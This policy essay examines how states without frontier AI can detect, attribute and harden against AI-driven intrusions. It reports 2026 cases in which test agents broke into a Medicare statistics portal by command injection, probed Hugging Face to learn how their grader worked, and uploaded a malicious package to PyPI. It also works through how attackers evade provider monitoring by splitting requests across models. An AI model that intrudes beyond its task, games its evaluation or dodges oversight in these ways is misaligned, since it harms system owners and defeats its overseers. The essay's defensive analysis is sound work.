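Attackers with far more money and skill than the defenders have often failed to stay hidden. In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, investigated a complaint from Iran about computers that kept restarting. Its staff found a program that spread through a previously unknown flaw in Windows and was signed with a key stolen from a Taiwanese hardware company. The program was Stuxnet, which journalists have attributed to the United States and Israel.

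VirusBlokAda did not know what Stuxnet was for. Larger companies and Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, took several months to work out that it sabotaged uranium centrifuges. By the time VirusBlokAda found it, Stuxnet had probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. Somebody had submitted an earlier version to a public virus-scanning service in November 2007, but nobody recognised it as dangerous.

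In September 2011 the CrySyS laboratory at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics was helping a company investigate an intrusion when it found Duqu, malware that shared code with Stuxnet but collected information instead of causing damage. The laboratory released a free program that looked for suspicious traces, such as files whose contents were too random for their type. These checks could find altered versions of Duqu that no longer matched the original signature.

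Dutch intelligence found Russian hackers in a different way, by breaking into the hackers' own network. Dutch journalists reported in 2018 that the country's spies had entered a Moscow network in 2014 that was used by a group called Cozy Bear, and had watched its members through a security camera. In November 2014, the Dutch warned the United States that the group was inside the State Department's computers. This is good evidence that a smaller state can learn things a larger one doesn't know, but weaker evidence about ordinary detection, because few states could repeat the operation.

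In the SolarWinds intrusion, by contrast, the United States, a very capable state, failed to notice an attack on its own networks. Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to a network management program made by SolarWinds, an American company. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the attackers used it to get into at least nine federal agencies. The government's main system for detecting intrusions at civilian agencies relied largely on known signatures, and this attack did not match any. The attackers also used servers inside the United States, where the National Security Agency had no general authority to monitor networks.

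FireEye, a private security company, found the intrusion in December 2020 after the attackers had broken into its network. Its staff noticed that somebody had registered a second phone to approve logins to an employee's account, and the employee said it wasn't his. They traced the intruder back to the SolarWinds update. In May, the Justice Department had noticed strange traffic from a server running the SolarWinds program, but investigators had not found the cause.

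| Operation | Who found it | How long it ran unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | VirusBlokAda, June 2010 | About a year for the version found; at least two and a half years for an earlier one |
| Duqu | CrySyS, September 2011 | Probably at least nine months |
| Cozy Bear | Dutch intelligence, 2014 | The group had been active since about 2008; the Dutch then watched it unseen for one to two and a half years |
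| SolarWinds | FireEye, December 2020 | About fifteen months inside SolarWinds and nine inside its customers |

These cases are good evidence against the strongest form of the equal-capability argument. VirusBlokAda found Stuxnet by investigating a computer that kept restarting, though it could not have built Stuxnet itself. FireEye had excellent investigators, but their first clue was an unfamiliar phone. The American agencies' great skill at attacking others did not protect the federal government, because nobody was looking where the intrusion was.

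The cases are also a biased sample, because they include only operations that were discovered. The discoveries came late, and Stuxnet was found after it had done most of its damage. The attackers were human organisations that made human mistakes. A small company in Belarus differs from the American government mostly in money, staff and access to secrets. An AI that made far fewer mistakes might not leave a restarting computer or an unexplained phone to investigate.

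### How long intruders stay, and who notices them

The median dwell time in the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who got remote computing jobs under false identities. These figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found yet, so the true times are probably longer.

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases. Outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%, usually by demanding money. Victims who detected the intrusion themselves took a median of nine days, compared with 25 days for those who heard from outsiders.

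A third is a large share for a government that wants to be self-sufficient in defence. Foreign police, security companies and allied intelligence services will probably notice some intrusions before the government does, so they need to know whom to call there. The same now applies to AI providers. Anthropic discovered the campaign it disclosed in November 2025 because the attackers were using its model. But Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attackers to spread their work over several models, leaving each provider with only a small part of the evidence. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI provider will be able to see what they are doing with it.

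Governments also need to keep their logs for longer. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers hidden access to a network, lasted 393 days on average. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they find the intruder, they no longer have the evidence of how it got in. Storing more logs is fairly cheap. If an average event takes up 500 bytes, 100 million events a day take up 50 gigabytes, so 400 days of logs would need about 20 terabytes, which fits on one or two large disks. Mandiant also recommends sending logs immediately to a separate system, because intruders delete them, and raising an alert if a machine unexpectedly stops sending them.

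Storage doesn't help with events that nobody recorded. Attackers who use BRICKSTORM prefer to target equipment at the edge of a network, such as routers, which often can't run ordinary monitoring software. A government can instead watch the traffic to and from this equipment. The work is dull and depends more on an accurate list of the equipment than on advanced AI.

Mandiant does not think that AI directly caused the 2025 breaches, so these dwell times mostly describe human attackers. Detection this slow may be much too slow for an AI attacker. The median dwell time of 14 days is about 22 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. An agent that had to hide would take longer, but a government that typically takes two weeks to find an intruder would often find the agent long after it had finished.

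### Rehearsing with open-weight agents

A state can find out how well its detection works by attacking itself. Open-weight models are suitable for this because no provider can refuse the state's requests. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting attacks when AISI and its American counterpart tested it. A basic rehearsal would go like this:

1. Copy part of a real network, including its monitoring but not its data, and disconnect the copy from everything else.
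2. Simulate ordinary work on the copy, so that the detectors have a chance to raise false alarms.
3. Give an agent an ordinary employee's account and a task, such as finding and copying a particular document.
4. Record the time of each of the agent's actions, each alert, and the moment when an analyst who does not know the schedule recognises the attack.
5. Repeat this with other models and instructions, then change the monitoring and see whether it catches more.

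The isolation is essential, as July's intrusion into Hugging Face showed. The rehearsal need not be expensive. AISI's exercise on its own platform took two weeks and cost less than £1,000 in model usage fees, although it also needed skilled staff and a good copy of the network.

The results would show which actions left no trace in the logs, how long the agent went unnoticed, and how many false alarms the analysts had to deal with. A few successful runs do not prove very much. If the defenders detect the agent in all of n independent runs, they can be 95% confident only that the chance of missing it is below

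1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This comes to about 14% after 20 runs and 3% after 100.

Even those limits apply only to attackers like the ones in the rehearsal. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the strongest models. A state that rehearsed with Kimi K3 would get plenty of practice at detecting the first half of the attack but very little at detecting the rest. In a separate test of exploiting flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 achieved the most serious result in none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights, achieved it in about 20.

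The state can partly make up for this by giving the agent a head start, such as an administrator's password, a map of the network or advice from a human expert. This tests whether the monitoring notices the later stages of an intrusion. But neither the agent nor the expert can try a method they don't know, so a better attacker might still get through even if the monitoring catches Kimi K3 every time. If the monitoring misses Kimi K3, it will probably miss a better attacker too.

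## Finding out that an AI was responsible, and whose it was

Once a government has noticed an intrusion, it needs to know who can stop it and who should be held responsible for the damage. If an AI may be involved, the government has to find out whether the intruder was an AI, which model it was, and who is responsible for it. The model and the people responsible can be from different countries. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the model was American, but according to Anthropic, the people directing it worked for the Chinese state.

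### The intrusions of 2025 and 2026

The table lists the main cases that have become public.

| Victim | Entry | Who noticed first | How | When the victim and its government learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About thirty organisations, in the espionage campaign | By September 2025 | Anthropic | Suspicious use of its coding agent | From September 2025, as Anthropic investigated |
| Mexican government bodies and a water utility | From December 2025 | Outside researchers | The attacker's conversations with the models | By February 2026 |
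| Three organisations, in Anthropic's tests | From April 2026 | Anthropic | Probably a review of old tests | Public at the end of July 2026 |
| Companies, in Meta's and Google's tests | By summer 2026 | Probably the developers | Unclear | Meta's case public by August 2026, Google's by September |
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI, on 11 August | A review of old tests | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September; the signals directorate heard on 15 September |
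| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face | Activity on its own systems | By 16 July 2026 |
| American government sites | Summer 2026 (probing) | Probably OpenAI | Unclear | Public by late September 2026 |
| New South Wales crime statistics office | Around September 2026 | OpenAI | Live monitoring of tests | Within 48 hours |
| An open-source project, in a British test | None | The project's maintainer | Checking the code on offer | At once |

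Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes the Anthropic test cases, and the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) covers the American government sites. Cyprus Mail mentions the Google and Meta cases in a single line. There are many more cases that nobody has described. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

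A developer noticed first in most of these cases, partly because developers have been searching their own records, which mostly reveal accidents in their own tests. An attacker who runs an open-weight model at home does not appear in any company's records, so the table probably overstates how well developers find intrusions.

The maintainer in the last row looks after free software that other people use. When an agent in a British test offered the project malicious code, the maintainer refused it without using AI, and didn't need to know what had written it. But this defence depends on somebody checking the code. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code that accepts uploads without a person reviewing them first, and the package ran on fifteen systems.

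### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is the best documented because the government tabled almost a hundred pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from those documents.

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an agent by having it look up answers on the internet. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, had to research public spending on medicines. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme, Medicare. This was on 18 June in the United States, and between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra.

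A portal of this kind is supposed to return figures on request, such as a table of prescriptions by state. The agent put commands for the server into its requests, and the server carried them out without requiring an account or password. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file and read it back. It also retrieved statistics that were not public.

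OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted anything or kept a way to get back in. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said the portal held only aggregated figures. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated".

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed billions of old test and training runs, which is how it discovered all this on 11 August. It then took thirty days to tell anyone in Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

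The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. Canberra time on 10 September, at an address where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia's security centre works around the clock, but its staff checked this inbox only once a day. They found the message at 2:12 p.m. on Friday 11 September, started checking the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) gives the same date for the report to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic spying and cyber defence agency. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

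| Stage | Days | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to OpenAI's discovery | 54 | Better monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia |
| Discovery to email | 30 | A duty to notify |
| Email to signals directorate | 5 | A contact that somebody watches day and night |
| Signals directorate to prime minister's office | 4 | An agreed list of people to tell |

The longest delay came before anyone at OpenAI or in Canberra knew there was anything to report. Most of the public anger was about the thirty days and the choice of mailbox, which were real failures.

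The delays also put the evidence at risk. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. An agency that did so would have lost its logs from 18 June on 16 September, the day after the directorate heard. It could then have done little to check OpenAI's account of what the company's agent had taken.

### Why the government's systems did not notice

Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. On 10 November his government published the investigation's eighteen recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). There is therefore still no official public explanation of that failure. At the parliamentary inquiry, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

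In 2024, Australia's national audit office (ANAO) had already found that Services Australia's arrangements for responding to and recovering from cyber incidents were only partly effective, and the agency agreed to ten recommendations. These weaknesses may help explain the slow response in September, but they do less to explain why nobody noticed the agent in June.

A likely reason is that the agent came in through a page that anyone could use, so there were no failed passwords or unfamiliar accounts to raise an alert. Its requests would have looked much like other requests for statistics unless a person or program examined their contents. The portal was old, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), and held no personal data, so it was probably not a priority for monitoring.

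The agent left at least one trace that simple software can find, the new file on the server. A nightly check that compares files with their fingerprints might have caught it, if the check covered that folder and the file was still there. A filter that rejects requests containing commands might have stopped the agent at the start.

None of this needs a frontier model, so the case offers little support for the equal-capability argument. Australia seems to have missed the agent because nobody was closely watching an unimportant server, much as American agencies missed the SolarWinds intruders. The unpublished findings could change this assessment.

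### Does it help to host the developers?

The record so far doesn't show that hosting frontier developers has helped the United States protect its own networks better than Australia. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government sites over the summer. The news in Australia had also come from OpenAI. The comparison is weak evidence, because probing a site is less serious than entering it, and American agencies may have noticed the probing without saying so.

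Hugging Face, which is based in New York, is a partial exception. It made its intrusion public within days. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement, that its agents were probably responsible. But Hugging Face is a technology company that works with AI models every day, so its success is better evidence of its staff's abilities than of its country's.

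OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare breach, even though it had some of the world's best models and complete records of what its agent had done. So owning frontier AI gives little advantage if nobody uses it to check the right records.

The United States does have the legal power to make OpenAI hand over records or stop a test, through its courts and agencies, while Australia has to ask, or threaten the company's business in Australia. That power makes it easier to establish what happened once somebody has raised the alarm. Personal contact is a poor substitute for it. Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in early September and said that Altman didn't mention the breach, which the company had known about for weeks.

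### What a provider can see

A victim sees only the traffic that reaches its own machines, and that traffic usually comes from a rented server or somebody else's hacked computer. The AI provider sees the operator's instructions, every command the model writes and every result it gets back. It also knows which account is making the requests and how the customer pays. In the espionage campaign, each of the roughly thirty targets could at best have noticed the intrusion into its own systems, while Anthropic could see that the intrusions were connected. Anthropic says it detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days tracing its extent, closing accounts and telling victims as it went.

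Providers still have to read these records, and there are a lot of them. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 specialised chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A government network that produces 50 gigabytes of logs a day would take a million days to produce that much data. Checking as the tests run is much faster. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's evidence that an alarm now goes off if a model in training uses the internet improperly. He said this was how OpenAI could warn New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

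Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government sites, but Australia cannot check this. For now, a state without its own AI depends on foreign companies to look for breaches and report honestly what they find.

Attackers can also limit what any provider sees by dividing the work. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe how the intruder in the Mexican case used OpenAI's GPT models together with Anthropic's Claude. A simplified example shows how this helps the attacker. Suppose an attack involves twelve suspicious requests, and a provider's software flags each with a probability of 10%. To avoid bothering innocent customers, the provider investigates an account only after two flags. If all twelve requests go to one provider, the chance of an investigation is

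1 − 0.9¹² − 12 × 0.1 × 0.9¹¹ ≈ 34%.

If the attacker sends three requests to each of four providers, each provider has about a 3% chance of investigating, and the chance that at least one does is about 11%. Pooling their flags would bring that chance back to 34%, but only if the providers could tell that the flags belonged to the same attack.

Splitting the work helps the attacker only because a single flagged request doesn't start an investigation. If it did, the chance of an investigation would be 72% however the attacker divided the requests. So providers could also make up for some of the loss by investigating after fewer flags, though this would cause more false alarms.

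With an open-weight model, there may be no provider. The best open-weight models are still worse at hacking than the best closed ones, but Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from tests of Kimi K3 that breaking into a weakly defended company network no longer requires a closed model. If an attacker rents computers to run an open-weight model, the rental company's records normally show who paid and how much data moved, but not what the model was doing. As more attackers use open-weight models this way, warnings from AI companies will cover a smaller share of attacks, and victims will have to rely more on what they can detect themselves.

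### Was it an AI, and which one?

Clues available to the victim, such as fast replies or obedience to a decoy's hidden instructions, don't prove that an AI was responsible, because ordinary attack programs are also fast and a person may be directing the AI. The Medicare server's logs would have shown some odd requests for statistics, but only OpenAI's records showed that an AI had made them and why.

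Whether the intruder is an AI may not matter much in the first hour, because the victim has to close the flaw and disconnect the machine either way. It matters more afterwards, because an AI may be doing the same thing to many other organisations at once, and its developer may be able to switch it off. It also affects how the victim interprets the intruder's purpose.

The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest example. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had taken part. It concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the program grading their test worked. A victim looking only at its own logs would more naturally have suspected thieves or spies, and might have accused a foreign government.

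A defender can sometimes identify the model by using decoys like those of Pasquini and colleagues and comparing its answers with those of known candidates. But an attacker can train an open-weight model further, and its answers may then no longer match. The candidates also have to include the right model, and they wouldn't include a company's unreleased test model, like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

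Even correctly identifying the model shows only who made it. An intruder's use of Kimi K3 is hardly any evidence of Chinese involvement, since anyone can download it. A hostile government might even choose a rival's model on purpose. Identifying a closed model is more useful, because the victim then knows which company to ask which account was behind the attack.

### Who is answerable

After an accident in a developer's test, it is fairly easy to establish whose AI was involved. In the Medicare case, OpenAI built the agent, ran it and gave it access to the internet. Legal responsibility is harder to establish, because Australia's main offence of unauthorised access requires that a person intended the access and knew they had no permission. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the agent to break in, or to have known at the time that it had.

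According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the Australian Federal Police had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. No prosecutor or court has therefore considered whether the agent broke current law, so the article goes too far in stating that it did not. Maurice Chiodo, an Australian mathematician at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued soon after the news broke that governments should try enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones.

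The Australian review asks officials to consider an offence of failing to prevent harm. A company would be guilty if a model it had developed caused harm and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose staff bribe foreign officials. The attraction is that prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone at the company knew what the AI was doing. They would still have to agree with the company on what steps are reasonable, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, says fines may not be enough to change behaviour and wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable.

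When someone deliberately uses an AI in a cyber attack, tracing the attack is much like tracing any other. A government has to connect the activity to particular people, and then connect those people to whoever gave them orders. International law holds a state responsible for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Using an AI agent doesn't change this rule, but it may remove some of the evidence. Investigators have often identified human hackers from their working hours, language mistakes and reused code, but an agent can work at any hour, in any language, and write new code each time.

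Anthropic didn't publish technical evidence that would let outsiders check its claim about who was behind the 2025 campaign. A small state that wanted to protest to Beijing would have had to rely on an American company's word. It could ask for the evidence privately, or ask an ally's intelligence service for a second opinion, and it would be sensible to arrange both before an attack.

### Duties to notify

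Most existing laws on reporting cyber incidents require the victim to make the report. In Australia, for example, operators of critical infrastructure must report the most serious incidents within twelve hours of becoming aware of them. But a victim can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and in the Medicare case only OpenAI knew there had been one.

Disclosure by developers is still voluntary in Australia (Computertrends, *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*). The government has promised that companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue (CNA, *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*). But the review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. The published text creates no new duty and sets no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18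 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government plans to put a bill to parliament in 2027. It also wants a new regulator (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome a duty to report.

Two laws elsewhere already require some reporting. California's Senate Bill 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This helps the EU's smaller members, since they share an office that none of them could easily run alone.

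However, both laws mainly cover much worse events, such as deaths or severe disruption, and an agent reading unpublished statistics would probably not qualify. Neither law is designed to warn a foreign victim, and reports under California's law go to California. A state without its own AI would do better with a rule requiring the developer to tell the owner of the affected system, and that owner's government, about any unauthorised entry, however small.

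Such a rule would also have to require companies to monitor their agents. If the deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, a company can avoid reporting by not looking for incidents. In the Medicare case, a three-day deadline would have brought the report forward by 27 days, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. Governments that test models should accept the same duty, because the agent that approached the open-source maintainer was in a British test.

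Early reports will sometimes be wrong or incomplete. OpenAI delayed reporting partly to understand the facts first, but Kwon now thinks it is better to send partial information. Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them. The Australian review suggests exploring protections like the existing limits on how regulators can use what victims of cyber attacks tell the signals directorate. That seems reasonable, as long as the protection covers the report and not the breach.

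### Identifiers, shared alerts and someone to call

An agent identifier is a digital signature attached to an agent's traffic. The company running the agent signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with a matching public key. The signature shows that the request came from that company, whereas anyone can fake a name in the request. If OpenAI had signed its test agent's requests in June, investigators could have answered all three questions at once from the portal's logs.

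OpenAI's public ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests, and engineers are working on a common internet standard for doing so. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to agree on compatible identifiers soon, before each company settles on its own system. They also want governments to require or encourage operators of critical infrastructure to use these identifiers. No general requirement exists yet.

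Identifiers mostly help with agents from companies that follow the rules. A spy will not sign their agent's requests, and a website can't refuse every visitor without a signature, because most of its visitors are people. An unaligned agent might also find a way to send unsigned requests. To make that harder, the company should add the signature in network equipment that the agent cannot control, and block any traffic that bypasses that equipment. A signature also doesn't stop an intrusion, and the victim still has to check the logs.

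Shared alerts help against attackers who split their work. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a standard format for warnings about agents, and an international exchange where AI companies, cloud companies and governments could combine what they see. Both are still proposals. Governments do routinely share other warnings, often through MISP, free software that began in the Belgian military and that a public cyber security centre in Luxembourg helps to maintain. This is encouraging because neither country builds frontier models. MISP could carry warnings about agents too, but companies would have to supply details such as the time, the target and the model. Privacy law and commercial rivalry will limit how much they share about their customers.

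People can also miss warnings because there are so many. The Australian Signals Directorate sent more than 4,400 in the past year, about twelve a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. An AI company's message that it has found its own agent on a government server is much rarer and should go through a separate channel.

The easiest remedy is a named office that answers at any hour and has the authority to alert everyone else. A government can set one up without a new law or any AI, give its contact details to every major AI company, and ask each company for a named contact in return. It should also publish the details for developers it hasn't thought of. OpenAI says it has learned to contact more of the government at once, but a small state can't count on every company doing the same. The state can test its own response by sending a practice warning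 in the middle of the night and timing how long it takes to reach the right people.

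## Hardening systems before an attack

Hardening means changing systems in advance so that attacks fail or do less damage. It can stop attackers that a government doesn't recognise. Most of the work is old and routine.

An attacker's skill can matter little if the target's software is up to date. In 2017 a program called WannaCry encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted British hospitals. It spread through a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency, one of the most capable attackers in the world, had kept secret until hackers leaked it. Computers with Microsoft's update were immune, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) points out that Microsoft had released it two months before the attack.

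### Lists and logins

The first step is an inventory of equipment and software that shows what outsiders can reach over the internet. Equifax, an American credit agency, didn't have a reliable one. In March 2017 it learned of a critical flaw in Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications. Its staff installed the fix within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before the company noticed in late July.

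Equifax relied on its employees to know which software ran where. A program can find out much of this by scanning the organisation's own network, and Murphy and Stone think AI could help by identifying each device from logs and traffic. Identifying devices this way is pattern-matching on the government's own data, so an older model would probably be good enough.

Strong login checks protect against stolen passwords. The best common kind uses a security key, a small device that holds a different secret for each website. To log someone in, the site sends a random number, and the key signs it together with the site's address. A fake site has the wrong address, so the signature it collects is useless on the real one, however persuasive the email that led the user there. Google began requiring security keys for its more than 85,000 employees in 2017, and said in 2018 that it had confirmed no takeovers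 of their work accounts since then. Keys don't help if the attacker already controls the user's computer or gets in through a flaw that needs no login.

### How familiar the weaknesses have been

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI campaigns seen so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, and AI does not yet help attackers break into systems with sound basic security. If that is right, a state without its own AI could protect itself quite well with ordinary security measures.

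The first half of the claim fits most of the evidence. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign mainly used free and unsophisticated tools, and NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses behind the surge in reports in November 2026. The second half is too strong, because the OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face used a previously unknown flaw, as Woodward and Rogoyski themselves report.

The Medicare portal falls somewhere in between, because programmers have known about that kind of mistake for decades, but Services Australia apparently didn't know its portal contained one, and had no fix to install. "Familiar weaknesses" therefore covers two problems. Installing updates promptly deals with known flaws in common products, but somebody has to look for the familiar mistakes in everything else.

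AI is also making new software flaws easier to find. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Until the software's maker fixes such a flaw, installing every available update does not protect a computer from it.

Even the fix can help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows what was wrong. Murphy and Stone describe a researcher who gave GPT-4 the fix for a remote-login program and got a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). One of the two also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working only from the published descriptions and the history of code changes. Attackers can therefore turn fixes into exploits quickly without a frontier model.

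### Fixes that other people make

Still, fixes are the main way in which a state benefits from frontier AI that it doesn't have, as with the SQLite flaw that Google's Big Sleep found. Mythos likewise found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system common in servers and storage equipment. The flaw could give an outsider complete control of some machines until their owners installed the fix. Anthropic has also formed a group of technology companies, Project Glasswing, to find and fix flaws in critical software with Mythos, and has committed up to $100 million in usage credits. (Whether governments can use such restricted models themselves is a separate question.)

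The benefit is largest for popular software that updates itself and much smaller for software built into other products. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in a free encryption library that let attackers steal secrets from servers. The fix was simple, and companies that ran their own web servers could install it quickly. But the same library was inside industrial controllers and network equipment, whose owners had to wait for each manufacturer to rebuild and test its product. According to Murphy and Stone, this took weeks, and never happened where the manufacturer had gone out of business.

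Custom software gets none of this benefit. No foreign company will examine the software behind a national pension system unless somebody pays it to, and products used in only one small country get little more attention.

### The repair race

Suppose a manufacturer publishes a fix when a government has 1,000 exposed systems, and staff repair half of the remaining ones every H days. After t days, the number still open is

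1,000 × 2^(−t/H).

The table compares two repair speeds when the first exploit appears 20 days after the fix and when it appears one day after. The last column adds up the days each system stays vulnerable after the exploit appears.

| Half repaired every | Exploit appears | Systems still open | Total days open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Day 20 | 630 | 27,300 |
| 5 days | Day 20 | 63 | 450 |
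| 30 days | Day 1 | 977 | 42,300 |
| 5 days | Day 1 | 871 | 6,300 |

If the exploit takes 20 days to appear, repairing six times as fast leaves a tenth as many systems open. If it appears the next day, the same speedup leaves 871 systems open instead of 977. Faster repair still cuts the total time attackers have by about 85%, which helps against people who work through their targets slowly, but an attacker with enough copies of an AI could try all 871 systems on the first day.

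The government would have to repair half of the remaining systems about every seven hours to have fewer than 100 still open after one day. Automatic updates can achieve this on office computers. Servers and industrial equipment are harder to update quickly because an update can break them. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) notes that attackers care most about scale and defenders about reliability. An attacker can try again after a failed attack, but a bad update can stop a hospital from working. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A reasonable compromise is to update a few machines of each type first, check that they still work, and then update the rest the same day.

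The formula also makes the defender's position look better than it is, because it assumes that staff eventually get to every system. If the inventory leaves out 20 of the 1,000 systems, those 20 stay open however fast the staff work. This happened at Equifax with one system that its inventory left out.

### Organisations that cannot keep up

Murphy and Stone doubt that most organisations will come close to these speeds. They write about "trailing-edge" organisations, which depend on old software, have few security staff and install updates late. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% required a login check besides a password.

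Organisations that don't install security fixes have mostly escaped harm because skilled attackers were scarce and had more profitable targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to end this protection by making attacks cheap enough to try on everyone. They worry less about whether AI favours attackers or defenders overall, since that question applies only to defenders who respond. An organisation that doesn't install today's fixes gains little from an AI that produces more of them.

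Buying better AI would not solve this quickly. A tool that watches networks needs fitting to each one, whereas a tool that checks code can work for many customers because programming languages are the same everywhere. The fitting takes skilled staff, who will be hardest to hire just after a wave of attacks. Organisations can also fail to act on what they already know. Auditors had told Equifax years earlier to make an accurate inventory and automate its updates. An AI might have found the forgotten application, but the same managers would have had to act on the finding.

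Murphy and Stone are mainly concerned with companies, though plenty of ministries and town councils would fit their description. They suggest starting with five reforms:

- give one senior person authority over security, including the power to overrule other priorities;
- consider suppliers' record of breaches and updates before buying from them;
- measure how long a critical fix takes to reach every machine;
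- use AI tools to review the organisation's own code;
- list all equipment and software.

Only the code review needs AI, and ordinary commercial tools can do it. Murphy and Stone also want governments to pay for security audits at organisations that can't afford them. A small state could have one central team manage updates and logins for all its minor agencies. Agencies could also use cloud services, where the provider installs the fixes, but they would then depend on a company that may be abroad.

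### Finding flaws with weaker AI

A state needs its own way of finding flaws in software that nobody else will check. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test programs that find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of real open-source code. The finalists' programs found 54 of the flaws (77%) and repaired 43 (61%), taking an average of 45 minutes per repair, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. DARPA has also published higher figures, 86% and 68%, apparently because it divided by the contest's 63 challenges instead of the 70 flaws.

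The programs also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Six were in C code and twelve in Java, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. CyberScoop reported that the programs repaired eleven of the Java flaws but none of the C ones. This is a serious gap because operating systems and industrial equipment rely heavily on C.

The seven teams in the final spent $359,000 on computing and AI models and found 72 different flaws, or about $5,000 per flaw. DARPA's lower figure of about $152 is the cost per successful task, which could be proving a flaw, repairing one or assessing a report. Because all seven teams searched the same code, one team working alone might spend less per flaw, but it would probably also miss some. These figures exclude the cost of developing the programs, but almost any government could afford $5,000 per flaw.

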